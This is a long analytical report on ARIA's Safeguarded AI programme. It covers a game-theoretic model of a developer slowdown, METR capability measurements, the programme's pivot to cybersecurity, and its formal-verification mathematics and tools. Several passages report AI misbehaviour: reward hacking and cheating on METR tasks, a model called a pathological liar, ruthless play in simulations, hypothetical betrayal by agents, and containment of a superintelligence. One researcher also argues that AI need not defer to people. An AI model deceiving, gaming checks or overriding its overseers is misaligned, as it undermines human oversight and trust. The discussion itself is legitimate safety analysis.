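| 5% | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.12 | Prisoner's dilemma |

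With the more modest beliefs of 13 years and 6%, the agreement would fail even sooner, once $q$ fell below 47%.

Most of the other assumptions matter less. If the safe route earned only 5% of the value during the delay, the 34% threshold would rise only to 39%, because most of the value comes later. The safe route could itself carry an accident risk of up to 24% before the game stopped being a stag hunt. The agreement is stable mainly because developers fear the alternative, and the strength of the guarantee contributes little.

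The discount rate is an exception. Dalrymple also tried a rate of 1% a year, at which developers care so much about the distant future that the threshold falls to about 9%. Governments sometimes use rates that low when they assess climate policy, but a company that has to repay its investors is unlikely to.

Dalrymple derived the 50% as the least confident answer to a yes-or-no question, not from evidence about AI. It can't be wrong by more than 50 percentage points, while any other figure could be. The same reasoning gives 50% for any catastrophe, including ones we know to be rare. Under Knightian uncertainty, which he wanted the modelling language to handle, he would have kept the whole range from 0 to 100%. We then couldn't use the model to determine which game the developers are playing. Any narrower range is a judgement, including the 0.6% for the safe route.

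The developers also have to share that judgement. Suppose one believes the risk is 50% and the other believes it is 10%. The second will defect. If the first knows this, it should race too, despite its fears, because racing gives it a payoff of 0.28 rather than 0.08. So the more optimistic developer can undo the agreement. An agreement among more than two developers is harder to keep. If a single defector could spoil it, and each of six rivals were independently 90% likely to comply, the chance that all six complied would be only 53%.

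### Two assumptions that failed

By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow was less likely than when the programme began. She redirected the programme towards "societal resilience", meaning making society harder to damage with AI, regardless of who builds the AI.

In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Dalrymple said more bluntly that everything he had done from 2022 to 2025 assumed that every developer with enough computing power to be dangerous would adopt his method or an equivalent one. He no longer thought this was politically feasible. He argued that coordination would be very easy if everyone believed the risk of catastrophe was 50% or more, but they don't, and the perceived risk has fallen since about 2024. He said slowing down is now "a dominated strategy" for many of the players, meaning that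 they would do worse by slowing down whatever the others do.

That is what his model predicts for any risk below 34%, and Dalrymple now puts the overall chance of catastrophe below 5%. "Very easy" is too strong, though, since even at 50% the model has a second equilibrium in which everyone races. The model also suggests that this failure is less harmful than it sounds. At a risk of 50%, racing leaves each developer 0.38 worse off than mutual safety. At 5% the difference is 0.13, and most of that comes from the prospect of losing the race, not from accidents.

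His other reason was China's reported effort to make the advanced chip-making machines that only the Dutch company ASML can now build. He argued that, whether or not the effort works, Chinese leaders have enough reason to expect success that a mutual slowdown is no longer viable. He also said that a government can hide a data centre under a mountain, whereas seismic waves reveal a nuclear test. Both problems make it harder for a rival to reach 57% confidence, even if everyone agrees about the danger.

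The programme was never well placed to build that confidence between Washington and Beijing. Dalrymple planned joint workshops, research visits and working groups, particularly with countries whose citizens are exempt from British security vetting for sensitive research, a group that includes the United States but not China.

The second assumption was that high-risk dual-use AI, which can serve both harmless and dangerous purposes, "might not be made openly available". ARIA says that rapid progress falsified this hypothesis. The programme had wanted to show that deploying AI for specific tasks, with guarantees, could be far less risky for organisations than offering a general-purpose chatbot. That comparison matters less to public safety once attackers can get a capable general-purpose model anyway.

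ARIA doesn't say whether "openly available" means that anyone can use a model through its developer's website or that anyone can download it. A developer can filter requests on its own website or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Everyone with a copy and enough computing power then becomes, in effect, another player in a game modelled with only two.

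### What governments and companies agreed in 2026

Some coordination has happened all the same. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the American and Chinese governments agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. In November, their presidents agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that this had nothing to do with competition, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The US had tightened its limits on China's access to chips only days earlier. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military agreement will work. An incident channel might stop an accident from turning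 into a war, but neither agreement includes a commitment to delay a model or prove anything about it.

The companies came closer to discussing what Dalrymple had in mind. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down together. Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports that he also wanted outside organisations to evaluate their models, and warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the internet. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day. This is some evidence against Dalrymple's view that the window for a slowdown has closed, since at least one leading developer apparently still thinks the danger is serious.

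But public support commits a developer to little. A developer would endorse the proposal whether it wanted its rivals to slow down so that it could safely do the same, as in a stag hunt, or so that it could win, as in a prisoner's dilemma. We therefore can't tell from the endorsements which game the companies think they are in.

Within a week, subscribers to the companies' chatbots had sued all four, alleging an illegal agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down together, but not to a company slowing down on its own. If they are right, the law permits a company to slow down alone, which has a payoff of 0.08 in Dalrymple's model, but forbids the agreement that would have a payoff of 0.66. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the US government for a narrow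 waiver for safety discussions.

Dalrymple still thinks a more limited deal with China is feasible. Both countries would stop publishing their most advanced models for download and offer them only through services that block dangerous requests. Each could keep competing for military and economic advantage, so neither would have to trust the other with its security. The deal would restore the restricted access that the programme had hoped for in 2024, but only for future models.

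### What a proven method is worth without an agreement

A method for proving systems safe would still be useful even if nobody agreed to wait for it. Dalrymple's leading example, which ARIA published in November 2025, is a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly connect over the public internet. An operator who installs one is harder to attack whatever AI developers decide. Ammann's three routes to impact don't depend on rivals holding back either. They are verified products for real users, an open toolkit that others can build on, and evidence that changes what engineers and regulators believe is achievable.

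Dalrymple's larger hope is now that well-behaved AI systems will use the toolkit to prove things to one another and form a coalition against rogue ones. This plan no longer assumes that developers will cooperate, but it does assume that most powerful AI systems will be well behaved, and the toolkit does nothing to make them so.

A finished method would also make a later agreement easier, because developers would have less time left to wait. Suppose a serious accident convinced everyone that the mainstream route carried a 25% risk. With ten years left to wait, the model gives a prisoner's dilemma, and developers race. With five years left, the payoff is 0.80 for mutual safety and 0.75 for defecting, so an agreement could hold. Dalrymple considers such a warning conceivable but unlikely. He also says the method would need to have been ready by now to prevent dangerous superintelligence.

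## What changed between November 2025 and May 2026, and why?

The machine-learning arm was to adapt frontier models to draft world models, search for certificates, and train controllers that are easy to verify. In his June 2025 call for a team, Dalrymple asked applicants to choose measures of progress and find out how well off-the-shelf tools already scored on them. Applicants also had to forecast how the scores would rise over two years, both from their own work and from general improvements in AI. ARIA would be paying £18m for the team's progress beyond those general improvements.

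The faster general models improve, the less a team like this adds. Suppose its training lets a model handle tasks four times as long as an ordinary model can. Ordinary models would catch up in 14 months if the length of task they can handle doubled every seven months, but in just over seven months, less than a third of the way through the contract, if it doubled every 3.6 months. The team could keep its lead by repeating the training on each new model, but only if the training still helped and the model's developer allowed it.

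In the November 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. He said he was responding to a trend across the last four or five models, and that METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had found the same trend. He now thought general models would soon make a dedicated team much less useful. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition, and the chief executive agreed in a single call.

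Dalrymple made the decision shortly before applications closed on 1 October, probably about two months before ARIA published this account on 28 November.

### What METR had measured

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it, METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times the successful attempts. It then gives the same tasks to AI models and fits a curve to each model's results. In one standard form, the curve is

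$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $\beta$ sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's "time horizon", the value of $t$ at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks the model can complete, not how long the model works, since AI is usually several times faster than people at the tasks it completes.

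| METR's estimate | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 16 hours |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 to more than 270 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

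The figure for o3 comes from a forum discussion under a post by tdko. When ARIA announced its decision, the newest horizon estimate was for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR gave it a range of 75 to 350 minutes and called it an on-trend improvement. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts o1, released in December 2024, at 40 minutes. METR had found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and at that rate 40 minutes would have grown to about two hours by November 2025. So METR's data showed progress only slightly ahead of the old trend, well within the margin of error. Dalrymple gave no figures for what he had expected, but he may have thought growth would slow.

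The big jump in METR's measurements came after the decision, but METR also became less sure of them. Lee reports a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it acknowledged that even the new set contained few tasks that the latest models couldn't do (METR, 2026). By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended heavily on how cheating was scored. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 if it counts as success.

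In November, METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used harder tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a time horizon of about a working week for models such as GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, that horizon is about 15 times the figure of a year earlier, although the tasks have changed since then. METR also investigated Anthropic and found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. Dalrymple's forecast was therefore right about the direction and, if anything, too cautious.

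### Which jobs could a general model take over?

Critics doubt that METR's numbers are a good guide to ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic because a computer can score them, they involve no other people, and mistakes rarely have consequences. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks would suggest the same success rate on tasks more than 30 times as long.

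Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that succeeding half the time is a low bar. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview succeeds 50% of the time on 16-hour tasks, but 80% of the time only on tasks of about four hours. On the curve, those two figures imply that $\beta$ is about 1 and that the model would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. The ten-minute figure is a rough extrapolation, because METR doesn't publish a 99% figure, which would take many more tasks to measure.

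These objections matter less for certificates than for most work, because a checker can score every attempt at a proof automatically and one success is enough. If a model succeeded half the time and its attempts were independent, ten attempts would all fail only about once in a thousand. In practice, repetition helps less. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

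A year after the decision, the evidence that general models can replace a specialist team is much weaker for drafting world models, where someone has to judge what to include, than for finding proofs. In METR's November 2026 tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

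Better models also couldn't replace the organisation that Dalrymple had wanted to host the work. That organisation was meant to keep powerful AI contained in a secure facility and release only narrower systems with guarantees. No other part of the programme took over that role.

### Cybersecurity and a new director

ARIA then reviewed the rest of the programme. In early 2026 it cancelled the second applications phase and made cybersecurity the main focus, again citing the pace of AI progress. In the November interview, Dalrymple had given two reasons for moving towards software. First, he expected AI to change society sooner, so the programme needed results sooner, and people can quickly find out whether software works. Second, he expected AI agents to carry out long research projects by themselves, and he wanted a toolkit that people could use to oversee the agents and that the agents could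 extend.

He hoped that AI companies would train their models on the toolkit's problems, since a proof checker gives feedback that is hard to cheat. Under the new plan, ARIA would publish its tools and leave the companies to teach models to use them, instead of paying a team to do so as it had originally planned.

ARIA announced that Dalrymple would become technical advisor and said he had made the decision himself after establishing the programme's technical foundations. Nora Ammann had been the programme's technical specialist since before it began, and ARIA said she had effectively been running it alongside him. She also took part in the conversation that ended the machine-learning competition. The change of director therefore didn't bring in anyone with a fresh view of the toolkit.

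In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann wrote that the £18m for machine learning had gone to the toolkit, to make it more ambitious and speed up the work. But the £18m, the earlier contracts and the cybersecurity awards add up to £69.4m, about £10m over budget, so either ARIA later used some of the £18m for cybersecurity or one of the other published figures is no longer correct.

### The two theses compared

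Ammann's thesis starts from the problem that AI agents now write software much faster than anyone can check it. She claimed that they can write more in an hour than human teams used to write in months. As support, she cited a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which would take engineers an estimated two to 17 weeks. Only the top of that range amounts to months, but the example still shows why checking has become a bottleneck.

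| | 2024 thesis | 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Show that AI can be valuable in a critical field under quantitative guarantees | Make modelling and verification fast enough to keep up with AI |
| Main users of the toolkit | Experts in fields such as energy, with AI helping to draft | Fleets of AI agents, with people directing and auditing them |
| AI that does the work | Frontier models adapted for the purpose | General models as they become available |
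| World models | Required for every deployment | Needed for physical systems, but only one of the things the toolkit handles |
| First applications | Physical systems such as grids | Cybersecurity |
| Value sought | Billions of pounds | Hundreds of millions of pounds a year |
| Route to impact | A consensus that powerful AI needs a gatekeeper | Verified products, an open toolkit, and evidence of what is possible |

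The change in the role of world models makes the programme's task much easier. A proof about a program still depends on a model of the programming language and the processor, but people designed both, so the modeller can work from a written definition instead of having to measure unpredictable behaviour, such as a lorry driver's. Ammann still wanted to move on to grids, supply chains and medical devices later. For climate models and other scientific work, she suggested checking models for consistency rather than correctness.

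Having AI agents as the main users changes the design of the software. Ammann wanted each agent to work on its own copy of a shared database, so that many could try different proofs at once. The database would accept a theorem only with a valid proof. It would keep both failed and successful attempts, and when two agents' changes clashed, it would identify the broken rule. People would focus on specifications and assumptions.

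The mathematics barely changed. Ammann kept the single modelling framework built on category theory, the σ-compact state spaces, the combination of ordinary probability with Knightian uncertainty, and most of the list of certificates. The end date also stayed the same.

The new plan depends more on AI built by others. Ammann listed as an open question whether the programme should assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". This matters because a checker can't make an uncooperative agent look for a good proof, or stop it from persuading people to accept a poor specification.

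### Why Dalrymple turned to another approach

Dalrymple came to believe that AI was becoming more trustworthy, and he explained why in his mid-2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution. He said he first noticed the change in models released in 2025, before the machine-learning arm closed, so it may have influenced him. But the reasons he gave ARIA at the time concerned only what AI could do, and ARIA never cited greater trustworthiness as a reason.

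As a child, Dalrymple had read the futurist Ray Kurzweil and assumed that very intelligent machines would also be wise. Then AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without studying any human games, and beat an earlier version that had learned from people. He concluded that AI could acquire dangerous abilities without anything like human values. He spent some time at Oxford looking for a way to train a machine to be wise, didn't find one, and turned to containment and formal methods, which led to Safeguarded AI.

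He kept questioning new language models to see whether they were becoming wise. He thought they weren't, up to and including OpenAI's o3, which he called a pathological liar. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were the first to impress him. He thought two later Claude models were steps backwards but Claude Fable 5 was back on track.

Dalrymple's explanation starts from the finding that a model fine-tuned on examples of insecure code may also begin to praise Hitler. He infers that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of one scale, so training in one kind of behaviour moves all the others too. In his account, human writing on average starts a model slightly towards the good end. Training it to judge its own answers against good principles moves it further that way, whereas rewarding it only for passing tests teaches it to deceive. He also thinks customers reject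 deceptive products, which gives companies a reason to correct the problem.

Dalrymple calls his new approach "Alignment with Awakening". Developers would train models more heavily on the texts of the world's wisdom traditions and have models grade their own work. The ideal is the bodhisattva, a figure in Buddhism who serves all beings but refuses to do harm. He no longer wants AI to defer to people in every case, because he thinks current models are better than the average person at judging what a model should do. The gatekeeper workflow, by contrast, was designed for AI whose judgement nobody could rely on.

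This also changed his view of one use for the toolkit. In November 2025 he had recommended proof checking as a source of training feedback, but by mid-2026 he was telling AI companies to stop training models on automatically checked rewards. He accepted that proofs in Lean might be an exception for now, but expected more capable systems to find ways round those too, perhaps by proving a subtly different theorem.

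### What he still wants proofs for

Dalrymple still thinks formal verification can do a lot against cyberattacks, which he considers the easiest kind of attack to defend against. He wants AI agents to produce verified operating systems for phones and computers, and verified barriers between browser tabs. Outside computing, he suggested proving that an automated factory can make only protective masks, so that nobody has to worry about it making drones.

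Dalrymple's most ambitious proposal is for a world that had time to wait. People would keep a superintelligent AI in a sealed computer and give it only problems with a single right answer. To get a mask design, they would specify the mask's cost, weight and efficiency, then add perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as the smoothest possible shape. The AI would have to prove that its design was the unique best one, so it would have no freedom to hide a message or a weapon in it. Dalrymple estimates that tasks of this kind account for 5 to 12% of GDP. The method would still depend on a good specification. If its writers forgot to require that the mask be non-toxic, the best design might be poisonous.

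The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, worried that a world model only moves the uncertainty from the AI to the model. Dalrymple replied that the best scientific theories are short, even when the designs and proofs that depend on them are too complicated for anyone to follow. People could therefore audit the assumptions, though he thought this might take hundreds of thousands of scientists. They would use the model to prove limits, such as a chance below 1% of three hurricanes at once, rather than to forecast the weather years ahead. This is a fair answer to doubts about the laws of nature, but it doesn't help when companies have never recorded how their own supply chains work, which was the problem HASH encountered.

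### How much does the 5% leave out?

Dalrymple's estimate of the chance of catastrophe was in the seventies in 2022. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 he lowered his estimate of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no more progress. By the middle of the year he put the chance of doom below 5%. He divided it into five risks of about 1% each:

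- He is wrong that advanced AI tends towards wisdom.
- Solar farms outcompete people for the land they need to grow food.
- Someone misuses AI to cause a catastrophe, probably with a biological weapon.
- A country attacks with an AI weapon, wrongly believing that it has a decisive advantage.
- Two powerful but violent coalitions go to war.

He also gave a 20 to 30% chance of a "somewhat dystopian" concentration of power, which he doesn't count as a catastrophe. He is certain that biological humans will gradually lose all their power to AI, probably within about a century, but doesn't think this is necessarily bad. Someone who accepted all his forecasts but considered permanent loss of control a catastrophe would put the risk close to 100%.

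Dalrymple concedes that his evidence that models are wise is hard to share, because it comes mostly from long conversations with them. He told listeners not to change their minds just because he was convinced. A model trained on what people have written about wisdom would sound wise in conversation whether or not it behaved well elsewhere. Labenz pointed out that in simulated businesses run by the company Andon Labs, Claude played ruthlessly while GPT models played fair. Dalrymple blamed a training method in which Anthropic tells Claude it is in a test and should try to break things, though he said he couldn't prove this.

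Labenz also imagined an AI that does three months of work from one request but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of betraying its user. Dalrymple answered that if 20 AIs each had that chance of defecting on a given day, a majority would never defect together. That is true if they defect independently. If they are copies with the same flaw, all 20 may defect at once, and a daily risk of 1 in 1,000 adds up to about 31% over a year. Dalrymple wants coalitions to use models from different companies, but he thinks giving copies of one model different instructions would probably provide enough variety.

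Some alignment researchers share part of Dalrymple's optimism. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. But Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because models aren't yet much more capable than people. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed that the hard part will be overseeing systems that are much more capable than people. Dalrymple's observations come from models that people can still mostly evaluate, so they can't establish what will happen with models that people can't.

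Dalrymple thinks his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, comes down to whether there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover. He believes there are. As he understands Yudkowsky, a superintelligence could pursue almost any goal, and human values are worth passing on to it because they are ours. If Yudkowsky is right, greater intelligence alone won't make AI any safer.

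## What have the theory and toolkit teams produced?

The theory teams were due to deliver their definition of the languages in September 2026. Azimuth reported that Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to write a 300-page "thesis" on the whole system by then. In May, Ammann still described a "reference definition" as a goal of the programme. Myers works for the British arm of the Topos Institute, a non-profit that employs many of the category theorists involved. No title on the institute's blog up to 9 November announces a finished definition, though the team may have released it elsewhere. Some of the mathematics it would contain is already public.

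### When safe parts make a safe whole

Dalrymple ended the 2024 appendix by asking whether proofs that the parts of a system are safe could yield a proof that the whole is safe. The programme's most direct answer is *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026). Assume-guarantee reasoning dates from the 1980s. An engineer can rarely prove that a component is safe whatever happens around it, so she proves that its outputs meet one condition (the guarantee) as long as its inputs meet another (the assumption).

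Take a machine that moves in steps. Let $\varphi$ pick out its safe states, $\alpha$ the inputs it can cope with, and $\gamma$ the outputs it promises. The engineer has to prove two things:

$$\varphi(s) \text{ and } \alpha(i) \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi(\text{next}(s,i)), \qquad\quad \varphi(s) \;\Rightarrow\; \gamma(\text{output}(s))$$

When several machines are joined, their guarantees, together with the whole system's assumptions about its surroundings, must imply every machine's assumption. They must also imply the whole system's own guarantees. If they do, the whole system is safe. Checking each machine separately can save a lot of work. Ten machines with ten states each have 10 billion combined states, but checking them separately covers only 100.

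It also addresses the concern about circular reasoning, at least for machines of this kind. Suppose the grid team relies on the epidemic team's guarantee and vice versa. Each machine's output depends only on its present state, so if both machines are safe now, both guarantees hold now. Both teams' assumptions are then met, so both machines are safe at the next step. The reasoning isn't circular because safety at each step depends only on the step before.

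Capucci and Myers prove a second rule for replacing one model with another. If every step of a detailed model corresponds to a step of a coarser one, a safety proof for the coarse model also holds for the detailed one. An engineer could certify a simplified model of a grid, provided the real grid's behaviour maps onto it exactly.

### The same rules for continuous systems

For quantities that change smoothly, Capucci and Myers replace "safe or unsafe" with a Lyapunov function, the energy-like number that falls as a system settles. A component with an input may gain energy from that input, so the requirement becomes, in simplified form,

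$$\frac{dV}{dt} \le \alpha(\text{input}) - V$$

The system loses energy at a rate that depends on how much it has, and the input can add at most $\alpha$. Small disturbances therefore cause only small deviations, and the system settles if the input stops.

An invented example with two components shows how the proofs combine. An outside disturbance $a$ pushes the first component, which pushes the second with strength $k$:

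$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + a, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -y + kx$$

Let $V_1 = x^2$ and $V_2 = y^2$. Since $2xa \le x^2 + a^2$, and similarly for the second component,

$$\frac{dV_1}{dt} \le a^2 - V_1, \qquad \frac{dV_2}{dt} \le k^2 x^2 - V_2$$

The second component can cope with its input only if $x^2$ stays small, and $x^2$ is exactly $V_1$. Adding the two lines gives a bound for the whole:

$$\frac{d(V_1+V_2)}{dt} \le a^2 - (1-k^2)(V_1+V_2)$$

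Capucci and Myers use the word "slack" for the part of the drain that the connection uses up, which here is $k^2$. The proof works if some of the drain is left over, and with $k = 0.5$, three-quarters of the drain remains.

With $k = 2$ the proof fails, although the chain is stable. The engineer can make the proof work by counting the second component's energy at an eighth of its value, which reduces the slack from 4 to a half. But if each component also affects the other, as in the earlier pair of equations where each part was stable but the whole was not, the slack at $k = 2$ is at least 4 however she weights the two parts, so the method correctly does not certify the pair. For that kind of loop, with $k$ positive, the pair is stable exactly when $k$ is below 1, and the proof succeeds in exactly those cases.

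Control engineers already knew that stable components stay stable in a chain, and Capucci and Myers cite an earlier proof. They add a common form for two kinds of argument that people usually learn from different textbooks, which is useful for a shared language. However, their general construction did not cover the Lyapunov case, so they built that one separately. They left software for later, along with a fuller treatment of systems that involve chance, so the Lyapunov result does not yet cover a grid whose power stations fail at random.

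### Promises about what happens eventually

The rules above can be used to prove that something bad never happens. A grid operator also wants to know that power will return after every outage. Temporal logic is the standard notation for such requirements, and Mirco Giacobbe's ARIA project aims to certify that systems involving chance meet them.

Capucci and Myers outline a method in which the engineer attaches a small state machine to the system to record whether a promise has yet to be fulfilled. For power cuts, it needs two states, "supplied" and "waiting". She then looks for a certificate that covers the system and the state machine together.

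Suppose a repair crew has a 1 in 4 chance of restoring power in any hour. Let $V$ be 4 while customers are waiting and 0 once they have power. If they are waiting now, the average value of $V$ an hour later is

$$\tfrac34 \times 4 + \tfrac14 \times 0 = 3$$

This is 1 less than before. Since $V$ can't fall below zero, a general theorem implies that the wait ends with probability 1 and lasts at most four hours on average.

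Giacobbe, Alessandro Abate and Diptarko Roy published a version of this method in May 2024, before ARIA had chosen its theory teams, so the basic idea didn't come from the programme. The programme's contribution could be to connect the idea to the shared language. Capucci and Myers believe they can extend their rules to these certificates, but they haven't yet done so. The extension would let separate teams certify separate parts of a system with random faults.

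### Probability in diagrams

Liell-Cock and Staton's result on probability still has the clearest use for the language. They labelled unknown proportions so that programmers could safely reorder lines. Filippo Bonchi at the University of Pisa leads a second line of work, on diagrams. *Convex Biproducts, Stochastic Matrices and Tape Diagrams* (2026) acknowledges ARIA's support. A stochastic matrix is a table of the chances of moving from each state to each other state, with every row adding up to one. Bonchi and Cipriano Junior Cioffo have also written about "tapes", diagrams that they treat as stochastic matrices of smaller diagrams. Modellers who draw systems as boxes and wires need something like this to show that a system does one thing or another by chance.

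Bonchi and Cioffo have another paper, due to appear in 2026, on completeness for one such notation. A set of drawing rules is complete if it can turn any diagram into any other diagram with the same meaning. This matters for a toolkit because software can then show that two models are equivalent by redrawing them, without calculating what either does.

Other papers that acknowledge the programme are less closely related to its central problem. *A Diagrammatic Basis for Computer Programming* (2025) acknowledges discussions at an early stage of the work in 2022, before the programme existed. *Mathematical foundations for symmetric programming and reasoning* (2026) lists ARIA as a funder alongside the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and the US Air Force. Both papers had several funders, and some of this mathematics would probably have appeared without ARIA.

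### What someone can do with CatColab

CatColab, the Topos Institute's modelling website, is the easiest piece of software to try. The institute's *Introducing CatColab* (2024) announced the first version in October 2024, four months before Dalrymple called for software teams. A user opens a notebook, chooses a "logic" that determines what the model can contain, and adds cells. One logic is for drawing stocks and the flows between them, and another is for laying out the structure of a database. Several people can edit a model at once. CatColab has a stable version and a development version with newer, less reliable features.

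The Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) describes how users could draw Petri nets and analyse them in three ways as of January 2026. They could run a simulation that treats tokens as smoothly changing quantities, run another that moves individual tokens at random, or check whether the net can reach a given state.

The third analysis could handle the traffic lights from the start of this account. In the model, each light has a place for "red" and a place for "green", and the two lights share a single token called "permission". A light needs the token to turn green and gives it back when it turns red. The user can then ask whether both lights can ever be green at once. They can't, because there is only one permission token. This is a small safety proof about a model, of the kind the programme aims to produce on a far larger scale.

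Users could also build a model out of other models. The Topos Institute's example starts with a two-part diagram of how predators and prey affect each other. A user who wants to model grass, rabbits and foxes imports this diagram twice. The rabbits are the predators in one copy and the prey in the other, and CatColab joins the copies at the rabbits. Someone who later corrects the predator–prey diagram doesn't have to redraw it for every pair of species.

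In January this worked only for the simplest class of logics. The random simulation was the first analysis in CatColab to involve chance. Users had only just become able to delete documents. The release notes don't describe any way to state a limit on the probability of harm or to check a certificate. The Topos Institute released two more versions, in March and June.

There is some sign of interest outside the programme. Nathaniel Osgood, who helped create the epidemic-modelling package StockFlow, published a post called "CatColab for Model Building" on the Topos blog in July 2025, but he has worked with these mathematicians for years. In January 2026 the Topos Institute said that CatColab was far enough along for the institute to start "serious conversations" with experts in other fields about what they need. It planned to take part in a workshop on modelling in global health, which is a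 reasonable next step for a research tool but still far from an electricity company depending on it.

### Tools for the programme's own teams

Ink & Switch, the lab whose site hosts HASH's project notebook, is also one of ARIA's software teams. Its *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI* lists three main goals for 30 months of work. GAIOS is meant to be a shared workspace where people and language models carry out safety-critical tasks together. Geolog is meant to store data in a form that many people can edit and audit, and Clearcut to give the programme's mathematicians better tools for collaborating. The lab wrote of the programme's goals as a whole that "failure to achieve all of them is the likely outcome", but it expected to leave behind useful open-source parts.

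Ink & Switch's *Tenfold*, a newsletter from some time after September 2025, describes GAIOS in more detail. The other teams are supposed to bring their modelling tools into it so that they get version control without building their own. GAIOS relies on Automerge, the lab's existing software for merging edits that people make on separate copies of a document. By the time of the newsletter, the lab had connected a new system for controlling who can open each document, but the menu for sharing documents was an early prototype and the lab hadn't yet added end-to-end encryption. Automerge's server sometimes timed out when documents were large or very busy, and large numbers of AI agents would put far more strain on such a server than people do. The lab was testing a replacement that sends only the pieces that have changed.

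Geolog is closer to the mathematics. In *An introduction to the geolog project*, Lynch (2026) says that several ARIA-funded researchers are working on it and that it has "some controversial theses". Obsidian Systems, a software consultancy, hosts the code for a prototype of the same name that appears to come from the same project. The company's *Geolog Project Notes* (2026) describes a program in which the user declares kinds of thing, relations between them, and rules. The rules are in geometric logic, so each has roughly the form "whenever these facts hold, those facts hold too".

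For example, one rule might be that if substation A is live and a closed line connects it to B, then B is live. Starting from one live substation, the program applies the rule wherever it can, adding each new fact until there are no more. Database researchers call this procedure the chase, and it doesn't always end. If another rule requires every substation to have a newer substation as its backup, each backup needs its own backup, and the program could go on adding substations for ever.

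Obsidian Systems' *Geolog* (2026) says that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote its introduction and "this entire project, really." Another Obsidian Systems note, which compares the prototype's advertised uses with what it does, reports that it handled only toy Petri nets, its proofs in Lean were still in progress, and it lacked the basic features of a working database. An AI system can evidently turn a design into a running prototype quickly, which was part of Dalrymple's reason for changing course. But the design may not be settled, since Obsidian Systems was still debating in its notes how Geolog should store a proof that two things are equal.

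### A database that checks proofs

These tools are steps towards the backend that Ammann described in May 2026. Programmers normally keep software and proofs in text files. Her design would store each model, specification and proof as a structured object, so that an AI agent could find every component that depends on a certain cable without searching through text.

Structure matters most when two agents change the same model. Suppose a cable can carry 300 kilowatts and serves 28 homes, which may each draw up to 10. One agent lowers the cable's limit to 285 after an inspection, while another connects a 29th home. Each change is safe by itself, because 28 homes draw at most 280 kilowatts and 29 draw at most 290, which is within the original limit. Together, the changes allow 290 kilowatts of demand on a cable that can carry 285. Ordinary version control compares lines of text, so if the two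 edits are on different lines, it will merge them without reporting a conflict. Ammann wants the database to catch this kind of conflict.

She also wants checking a proof and checking a rule like this one to be the same operation in the database. When someone adds a home, the database would recheck only what the new home affects.

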